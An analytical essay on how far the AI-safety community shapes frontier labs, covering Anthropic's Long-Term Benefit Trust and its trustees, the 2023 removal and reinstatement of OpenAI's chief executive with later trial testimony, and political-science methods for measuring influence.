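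Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said that the trust could also block important decisions. That would go beyond the rights that Anthropic and its lawyers described in 2023, which included advance notice of such decisions but no veto.

### Who can overrule the trust?

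Reports have put the supermajority needed to change the trust without its consent at 85 per cent. If that means 85 per cent of the general vote after the listing, the trust would be hard to abolish. Nobody could reach that threshold without Founder LLC, because all the other stockholders together have 49.9 per cent. Even with Founder LLC's votes and their own ordinary shares, the founders would need about three-fifths of everyone else's votes.

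The founders seem to have an easier way to overrule the trust, using their employees' votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter article that goes through the prospectus in detail, concludes that the founders and employees together can do this. This fits with Business Standard's earlier report that employees would get stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The 85 per cent figure is a poor guide to the trust's security if founders and employees can act without outside investors.

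Fried preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could abolish the trust, but public investors can't outvote Founder LLC. The founders and their employees, who run the company the trust is supposed to oversee, are now best placed to overrule the trustees.

Anthropic's employees might refuse to help the trustees. The Irish Times reports that some are among those asking Anthropic to train new models more slowly, and they could side with trustees who wanted the same. But employees also receive shares in the company and work for its founders. OpenAI's staff had similar interests in 2023, when nearly all of them backed their chief executive against the board.

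Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but by then it may be too late for the trust to do the job its designers intended. Morley and colleagues write that the founders expect AI to become immensely powerful soon, and if the founders are right, the most dangerous decisions may come while they still hold the Class F share.

### The trustees since 2023

Of the first five trustees, only Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, was clearly an existential-risk advocate. Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research institute RAND, is a borderline case. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, but it covered extinction risks in general, and its main worked example was an asteroid strike.

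The other three had worked mostly on health, poverty or in effective altruist organisations. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, which runs health programmes in poor countries. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed several effective altruist projects. TheWrap linked both Christiano and Robinson to effective altruism. Robinson's job is good evidence that he belonged to the movement, but it does not show what he thinks about AI.

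Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at a new government institute for testing AI models. Their departures left no clear advocate of existential-risk arguments on the trust, which had only three members until Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

In January 2026 the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* notes that Bahl's and Robinson's terms had ended and that Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.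 Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist known for his work on the expansion of the universe, joined in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that one seat was still vacant.

Bernanke is the only one of the four who might count as an advocate. A business ethics professor who posts on an AI safety forum as spokeydoke points out that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Bernanke called it a compelling account of the existential risks that advanced AI could pose. That is stronger support than signing a general letter about AI, but weaker than making the argument himself. When he joined the trust, Anthropic published a more cautious quote from him about AI's enormous potential and its equally wide "range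 of outcomes".

| Date | Trustees | Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Shah, Bahl, Christiano, Matheny, Robinson | Christiano; Matheny is borderline |
| May 2024 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | None known |
| June 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Fontaine | None known |
| January 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | None known |
| October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs | Bernanke, on a generous reading |

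Advocates have never been a majority of the trustees, even counting both Matheny and Bernanke. Under the narrow definition, the trust may well never have had one. Christiano, the clearest advocate to have sat on the trust, has since taken a governance role at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

Cuéllar's move raises a different concern, because he oversaw Anthropic's management for about seven months before joining it. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, but one who hoped for a job there would have a reason to avoid quarrels with its executives. Nothing in the public record suggests that Cuéllar held back for this reason, but a ban on trustees joining the company for a year or two after leaving the trust would remove the temptation.

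### The directors

Anthropic's board had fewer advocates after the trust appointed a director for the first time, in May 2024. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, who is not known to be an advocate. Luke Muehlhauser stepped down at the same time. He counts as an advocate because he worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and had once led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which exists to reduce the risk from advanced AI.

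A year later the trustees chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah says they chose him for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges". Hastings had given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. His own statement mentioned economic, social and safety challenges but not a threat to human survival.

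Hastings is now the lead independent director. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Judging by public statements, the only advocates on the board are among Anthropic's founders.

One critical post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, says that at least one director chosen by the trust has no visible interest in existential risk. That seems to be true of all of them. They might still heed a warning from Anthropic's safety staff, but the evidence contradicts the claim that the safety community uses the trust to place its own people on Anthropic's board.

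### How the trust has used its powers

The trustees have been slow to fill seats. Anthropic told TheWrap in December 2023 that the trust already had the right to elect one of the five directors, but Kreps did not join the board until May 2024. The trust itself had vacancies for most of its first three years. The trustees all serve part-time alongside other careers, which could explain the delays. Still, trustees who meant to restrain management would probably have wanted their own directors in place early.

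The trustees reportedly hear about model launches in advance. They also reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company first gave only to selected organisations. If so, they were consulted on an important decision before it was made. Whether they influenced it depends on what Anthropic would have done without their advice, and a company with a dangerous hacking tool already has good reasons to restrict it, such as avoiding lawsuits and angering governments. The case for their influence would be much stronger with evidence that executives had planned a wider release until the trustees objected.

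The trust's public appointments of directors show that its legal right to choose them is real. But there is no known case of a conflict between the trustees and the founders, so it is unclear how either would act in a serious one.

### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written while the trust's terms were still largely secret. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, used a copy of the company's charter from the state of Delaware. It gave the voting thresholds for changing the trust and found nothing worse than expected, but the author remained concerned.

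At the time, people worried mostly about investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* noted that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mainly from Amazon and Google, and asked whether its structure could withstand pressure from companies of that size. Under the 2026 share classes, public investors and business partners cannot outvote the founders, which largely addresses that worry but does much less to protect the trust from the founders themselves.

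Anthropic defends the trust by arguing that AI may harm the general public, who cannot bargain with the company as customers and suppliers can, and that the law lags behind the technology. Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh the public's interests, but they would have little reason to do so when it costs money if only ordinary stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. The trust is meant to give them a reason, because it is a stockholder that gains nothing from a higher share price, and most of the directors depend on it for their seats.

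The designers had extreme events in mind, such as a decision on whether to test a model for catastrophic risks or rush it to market, and did not want the trustees to interfere in everyday business. They defended the failsafe by arguing that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such a thing right the first time, so someone had to be able to correct it.

The people who can overrule the trust might not be able to tell whether it is badly designed or doing its job. Suppose directors chosen by the trustees blocked a model worth tens of billions of dollars because they thought it might escape human control. The founders might believe that the trustees had misjudged the risk and that the override existed for just such a mistake. If the override is easy to use in that situation, it defeats the trust's main purpose, but if it is nearly impossible to use, the company is stuck with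 any bad trustees.

The trust has some power as it stands, so "powerless" is too strong a word. It can fill three board seats on its own, and the founders would need help to overrule it. A public fight with a former chair of the Federal Reserve could also hurt the company's reputation and share price, which gives the trustees some leverage beyond what the charter provides. The number of seats supports a more modest claim by Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by HeadTopics, that the trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a certain point.

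Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its membership supports this view. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in it. Their expertise is in global health, national security, financial crises and physics. The trust has had no AI safety specialist since Christiano left.

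A defender could answer that choosing directors does not require technical skill. Trustees can ask the company for information and consult experts, and people who have handled financial crises or run large institutions may be good at telling when executives are fooling themselves. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The Irish Times that the company will choose safety over profit, though he was not speaking about the trustees in particular. But if the danger is that a model only appears to be under control, a trustee needs to know what questions to ask. Appointing an AI safety researcher to the vacant seat would partly answer Mowshowitz's objection.

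By Anthropic's own account, the argument for existential risk influenced the trust's design. In 2023 the company listed "fundamental threats to humanity" among the harms that made special governance necessary, along with threats to national security and economic disruption. This ideological influence doesn't depend on who the trustees are.

### Are the co-founders advocates in control?

The co-founders have a better claim to control Anthropic than the trustees do. They hold most of the general vote, can fill three board seats and probably have a veto over a fourth through the nominating committee. Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. Under the SEC's broad test, the seven co-founders would very probably count as jointly controlling Anthropic. None of them has sole control, unlike Musk at xAI.

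Dario Amodei is an advocate under the wide definition. Advocates would direct the Class F vote if at least three of the other six founders also qualified, which is likely. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that the founders say they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. But a person can care about AI safety because of fraud, bias or cyberattacks, so each founder has to be classified by his or her own statements.

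One could also count all seven as leaders of an organisation whose purpose is to reduce existential risk, but only by classing Anthropic as such an organisation, which would settle by definition the main dispute between the company and its critics. Anthropic describes its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", which comes close to that purpose. But its charter states its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, and a company that builds frontier models is not obviously an organisation for reducing the risk from them.

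If enough of the founders qualify, people who believe AI may destroy humanity largely control a second frontier lab besides xAI. None of the seven is known to meet the narrow definition. The founders got their power by starting the company and then writing its share structure. No outside safety group appointed them or can remove them, and the body meant to check them has fewer safety specialists than it had in 2023. According to Mowshowitz, they tell investors in their prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI.

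## What happened when OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive?

Anthropic's trustees have had no known conflict with the company's executives, but on 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the AI safety community, which makes this the clearest case of people from that community using formal power over a frontier lab. They seem to have acted mainly because they no longer trusted Altman, although the dangers of AI probably made that loss of trust more serious to them.

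### The seat that came with a grant

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, first got a seat on OpenAI's board through a donation. *OpenAI general support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years that came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than OpenAI's use of the money.

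Open Philanthropy reasoned that a lab at the frontier would have far more influence over how AI turned out than a group that worked only on the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also admitted that it had earlier disagreed with OpenAI, which had stressed distributing AI widely when it launched, because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

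The same page disclosed several conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI at the time, while Open Philanthropy was funding it. They were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who ran the foundation. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two most important labs.

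Some people in the movement thought OpenAI had gained more from the deal than Open Philanthropy had. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained approval, because a major funder of safety work was now vouching for it. If he was right, the grant may have given OpenAI influence over the safety community as well as giving that community influence over OpenAI.

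Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. No known published review identifies one. Karnofsky was a director in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, but no public evidence shows that he changed its terms. He left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. His seat was a governance role with one vote, and it is unclear what he achieved with it.

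### The board of November 2023

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. She later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI because its nonprofit structure was meant to resist investor pressure (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). For a time, she was a trustee of the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures in Britain. Toner joined in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. She had worked for Open Philanthropy, then for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank started with Open Philanthropy's money. But OpenAI's directors chose new directors themselves, and the published terms of the 2017 grant gave Open Philanthropy no right to name Karnofsky's successor.

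| Director | Position | Part in the dismissal | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and board seat | Chief executive; rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair | Lost his board seat | President, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
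| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown think tank | Voted for it | Left the board |

Toner's and McCauley's past roles tie them to the safety community but don't show what either believed about human extinction. The clearest existential-risk advocates on the board were Sutskever and Altman, who had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction six months earlier. The board did not divide simply by whether members believed in the danger.

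Toner and McCauley also had only two of the board's six votes, so they needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to remove Altman. Sutskever had been considering removing him for at least a year. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his sworn pretrial testimony from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine to six and made four votes a majority.

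### From the vote to Altman's return

OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal on a Friday. The directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. Three more people left that evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and helped to supply OpenAI's computing power, said at first that it remained committed to Murati and her team, as O'Brien (2023) reported.

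Murati wanted Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. He soon threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

With that offer available, OpenAI's staff told the directors in an open letter to resign and reinstate Altman, or they might leave for Microsoft. Counts of the signatures differ because people kept adding their names. Particle News' *Musk and Altman trade new blows* gives about 738, while *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automated news summary, gives more than 750. The lower figure is about 96 per cent of a staff of roughly 770. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss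 Altman. He testified that he signed to save the company from destruction, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

The directors agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board with D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, which also added three people who had run large companies or foundations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

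### Was the dispute about AI risk?

Within days of the removal, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for endangering the benefits of AI (Fortune, 2023). Effective altruism is a somewhat plausible explanation for the removal, given where Toner and Karnofsky had worked. This explanation implies that the directors thought Altman was building dangerous technology too quickly and wanted someone who would slow down.

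The directors' first choice of replacement, Murati, doesn't fit Khosla's reading. She had led the development of ChatGPT, and the directors praised her leadership of OpenAI's products as well as its research and safety work. They didn't announce a pause or object to any particular model. Shear fits better, since he had said publicly earlier that year that AI might wipe out humanity and that he favoured a slowdown. But the directors turned to him only after Murati had taken Altman's side, and Shear wrote on his first day that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

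The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023 to investigate, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm also found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately in November and had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

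The review is less reliable because the new directors commissioned it, had good reason to want the matter closed and never released the full report. They stood to benefit from a finding that OpenAI's products were not the problem. The finding that their predecessors had told the truth about why they dismissed Altman is easier to believe, because the new directors had much less to gain from it.

### What the directors complained about

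Toner gave her account in a 2024 interview, which *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes at length. She said Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, until all four directors decided they could not believe him. She said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said they learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI expected little from the release and outside developers had been able to use the underlying model for months.

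Sutskever's complaints were mostly about how Altman managed people. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. In one example, Altman had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, he had neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demand to take over all of OpenAI's research.

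A dispute over one of Toner's papers was closer to AI risk. In October 2023 she published research that partly criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and Altman then tried to have her removed from the board, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Toner said he had lied to other directors to do it. Sutskever disliked the paper, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, and called its publication "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He supported removing her at one point, but weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

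Candour and safety are hardest to separate in the case of GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI released in November 2023. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether the general counsel thought the model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, which checked models for safety before release. Toner likewise said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance hired by Musk's lawyers, argued in court that a director could have thought GPT-4 Turbo perfectly safe and still regarded such conduct as grounds for dismissal.

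The allegation is uncertain. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that Murati was his only source for it and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not spoken to the general counsel. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" from the experience.

Several people connected Altman's honesty with the danger of advanced AI. Fortune (2025) quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", and Murati as saying in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with him leading the company to AGI. McCauley testified that the directors had doubted their ability to oversee the business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Someone who thinks a company may build the most dangerous technology in history will probably tolerate less deceit from its chief executive. Belief in AI risk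 may therefore have made the directors more willing to act on complaints that did not concern AI risk. That is a plausible form of ideological influence, but nobody has shown that these four directors would have kept Altman if OpenAI's technology had posed no such danger.

### The mission and the Anthropic call

The best evidence for Khosla's reading is an exchange after the vote. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The mission was to benefit humanity, and closing a company could in principle serve that purpose, but the remark horrified many people who thought a director's first job was to keep the company alive. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner's answer would be right, but he was sure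 that November 2023 was not such a case.

On the same weekend, the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, that he was "very unhappy" with the idea, and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner's reply that she did not arrange the call and that Sutskever is wrong about the other directors' support. Both agree that a call took place. Sutskever says the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

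The merger would have given a great deal of power to a rival lab whose leaders openly feared catastrophe from AI. The talks show that the directors were prepared to consider this in a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence of why the directors had removed the chief executive in the first place. Some people suspect that the merger was the plan all along. However, Sutskever did not know who had contacted whom, and a board that had just lost its chief executive, its president and several researchers had ordinary reasons to look for another management team.

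### The testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Most of what the public knows about the directors' reasons now comes from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders, and he asked the court to remove them. His lawyers used Altman's earlier dismissal as evidence that he could not be trusted, though it was not the main issue in the case.

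The people who had worked with Altman largely repeated their earlier accounts under oath. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause", according to Ortutay and O'Brien. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts" about what he was telling them. Murati complained of his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever drew the closest link to AI risk, testifying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

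Altman rejected these accounts. He told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused him of lying or misleading them, Altman said he disagreed with them.

All of these witnesses have something at stake. Altman was defending his job and reputation. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after a decision that many people considered disastrous, so they have reason to justify it. Murati and Sutskever left to start competing companies. But Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, so he is unlikely to have damaged its chief executive's reputation for financial gain. The agreement among the other four is impressive, but some of it originated with Murati. She supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and he passed her claims to the other directors without checking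 them.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The case therefore did not settle whether Altman lied to the board, despite the testimony against him. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

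### Why four votes were not enough

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, who had said a few months earlier that it was important that the board could fire him. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could remove the directors, and Microsoft had no vote. Legally, the four directors could have stayed in office and refused to take him back.

In practice, OpenAI depended on its researchers and on Microsoft, and the directors could command neither. The researchers could resign whenever they liked. Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion that year, and its data centres ran OpenAI's models. Once Microsoft offered to hire the staff, they could continue their work there under Altman. If they had left, the directors would have kept the name, the legal powers and perhaps a few dozen employees. The independent directors held no equity and could ignore the share price, but staff had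 money at risk because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

A director worried about existential risk would also have had to consider whether OpenAI's collapse would reduce that risk. If most of the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have built similar models there, under a board with no duty to put humanity first. Destroying OpenAI might have been consistent with its mission in principle, but in November 2023 it could have ended the nonprofit's oversight without stopping the work.

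The way the directors removed Altman weakened their own position. WilmerHale found that they had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected the removal to destabilise OpenAI, and Sutskever had thought employees would not feel strongly either way. He blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience.

Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Altman's recent attempt to remove Toner gave that fear some basis. If the directors had consulted Microsoft or the senior staff, someone might have warned Altman, and he could have organised against them before they voted. They won the vote by acting in secret, but then had to persuade hundreds of angry employees with no published evidence and no settled successor.

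The directors still obtained some concessions. Altman returned without a seat on the board, D'Angelo kept his, and an outside firm investigated what had happened. A campaigner with no formal role could not have obtained any of these. The directors could bargain because they had the power to dismiss the chief executive, even though they could not make the dismissal last.

The directors' silence, Microsoft's offer, the planned share sale and the staff's loyalty to Altman all worked against the board at once. A single case cannot show which of these was decisive, or that no board can ever overrule a popular chief executive. If the directors had published strong evidence on the first day, more employees might have hesitated to sign the letter. If they had told Microsoft earlier, it might have helped them find a successor, or it might have warned Altman.

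The directors were also asking employees to give up a leader in a dispute about his honesty. Staff who rallied to Altman might have backed the board if it had stopped the release of a dangerous model after a serious accident. OpenAI's employees have never publicly faced that choice, so the events of 2023 are poor evidence of what they would do.

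## How can one show that an idea changed a lab's decision?

Any claim that an idea changed a lab's decision depends on what the lab would have done without the idea. Nobody knows, for example, whether OpenAI's directors would have kept Sam Altman if they had thought AI harmless. Charters and share registers document legal control, but an idea may leave no evidence except the decision itself, which the lab could have reached for other reasons. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in cities, legislatures and lobbying, and much of what they learned also applies to companies.

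### Decisions, agendas and desires

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route does have power over the drivers. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, so his definition also covers influence through ideas.

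He expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that B acts in a certain way if A does something, and p₂ is the chance that B acts that way if A does not. In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so M is 0.3. The same calculation applies to Northlight, the imaginary lab whose head of research read an essay about biological weapons and delayed a model by two months. If the chance of a delay was 0.4 with the essay and 0.1 without it, the essay's author had an influence of 0.3 on the decision. If the chance was 0.4 either way, the author had no influence, even if the delay closely matched the essay's advice.

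Nobody can observe both probabilities for a single decision, because one of them is the probability if the essay did not exist. It is easier to check Dahl's other two conditions, that A acts before B responds and that there is some connection between them. Dahl imagined a company whose top officials comply whenever the president announces a new policy. The president seems to run the company, but someone then discovers that the head of sales had suggested every policy to him first.

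In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that studies of open disputes miss half of the subject, because people also use power to keep matters off the agenda. Suppose some of Northlight's researchers want the board to vote on whether to stop training larger models, but the chief executive never puts the item on the agenda. The minutes will show no dispute or defeat. People worried about safety could use the same power. For example, a review team might reject every plan to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before the plan reached an executive.

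Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that this idea confuses covert control with a general bias in how an organisation works. Northlight's board might never discuss a halt because the chief executive suppressed the proposal, or because hardly anyone at a company that sells AI models thinks to propose one. Only in the first case did a particular person prevent the discussion, but the minutes would look the same in both.

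Steven Lukes added a third kind of power, over what people want. He asked whether the supreme exercise of power was "to get others to have the desires you want them to have" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power*, 2013). Northlight's head of research, for example, might have read essays about AI risk as a student and chosen her career because of them. Ten years later, she would want to delay dangerous models without anyone lobbying her. Lukes was thinking of powerful people who secure compliance by controlling others' thoughts, which is more sinister than publishing an essay that a student is free to reject. But both are equally hard to detect. To know what would have happened without the essays, one would have to know what she would have believed and where she would have worked.

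### Why uncertainty gives experts influence

Executives are most likely to rely on other people's ideas when they don't understand a problem. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a collection of studies on international policy, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field that matters to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Governments deciding what to do about the ozone layer could not easily predict the results of their choices, so they turned to such a network. Haas thought that decision-makers often seek this kind of help only after a crisis or a shock.

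The AI safety community only partly fits this description. Its members care about preventing catastrophe and share many beliefs about how advanced AI could cause one. They lack a common policy project, since some want to build frontier models carefully and others want everyone to stop. They also struggle to agree on standards of evidence for an event that has never happened. Haas observed that political considerations tend to settle an issue when the experts split into factions. A lab that hears conflicting advice about AI risk can follow the experts whose advice suits it.

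Haas also recognised that decision-makers sometimes ask for advice to justify what they already want to do, and can blame the experts if the decision goes wrong. Northlight's managers might commission a report on biological weapons because they need a respectable reason for shipping an unfinished model late. The report could still have had an effect. According to Haas, experts whom politicians consult for political reasons may still move policy towards goals the politicians did not have in mind.

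To show that an epistemic community had influence, Haas recommended tracing its members' activities, identifying the outcomes they prevented and comparing organisations where they were active with others where they were not. The comparison should also cover the periods before and after they became active. Frontier labs are poorly suited to this comparison because there are only a few, they recruit from one another and their researchers read the same papers. If Northlight and its closest rival both started testing for biological risks, neither could serve as an example of a lab that had never encountered the argument.

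### Three measures of influence

Researchers who study lobbying have similar difficulties but more cases to work with. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the three methods they commonly use.

The most common method is process tracing, in which a researcher follows a decision step by step to find out what a group wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded and whether the group was satisfied with the result. Studying a single decision this closely can reveal nearly everything that might have affected it. But much lobbying happens in private, and researchers can easily mistake missing evidence for a missing causal link. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence. Interviews do not solve the problem, because lobbyists like to claim credit, officials like to deny that anyone swayed them, and people remember unconnected events as a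 connected story. Similarly, a campaigner talking to donors is tempted to claim influence over a lab, and the lab's spokesperson is tempted to deny it when talking to investors.

Process tracing also has no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür discusses a study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution. The fund was never set up, and the forum succeeded in moving decisions to the international level. The study still concluded that the forum was not especially influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought that a group which achieved its aims should count as highly influential. People could disagree in the same way about how much influence outsiders have on a lab that accepts their advice on testing but keeps training larger models.

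A second method is to survey the groups themselves, their rivals or informed observers about who has influence. This is fairly simple, and the answers can cover every route to influence, including help in choosing who makes the decisions. But such surveys measure perceived influence. Dür and a colleague found that campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence over European trade policy. The rival complaints that believers in AI risk run the labs and that the labs ignore them could have a similar origin.

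Reputation also doesn't show which issues a person influences. Dahl criticised a study of a Southern city in which local leaders named the ten of 40 people they would choose to decide on a community project. The question did not distinguish taxes from schools, so the answers could not show whether the same few people dominated both. At a lab, a respected safety researcher might have much influence over testing and none over pricing. Observers may also repeat what they have read, so a run of articles about effective altruists' power could create the reputation that a later survey records.

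The third method, which Dür calls preference attainment, compares outcomes with what each group wanted. It can detect influence that nobody witnessed, because even secret lobbying should affect the result. One study he describes covered 15 European legislative proposals. For each interest group, the researchers took the distance between a government's first position and the group's ideal, then subtracted the distance between the government's final position and that ideal.

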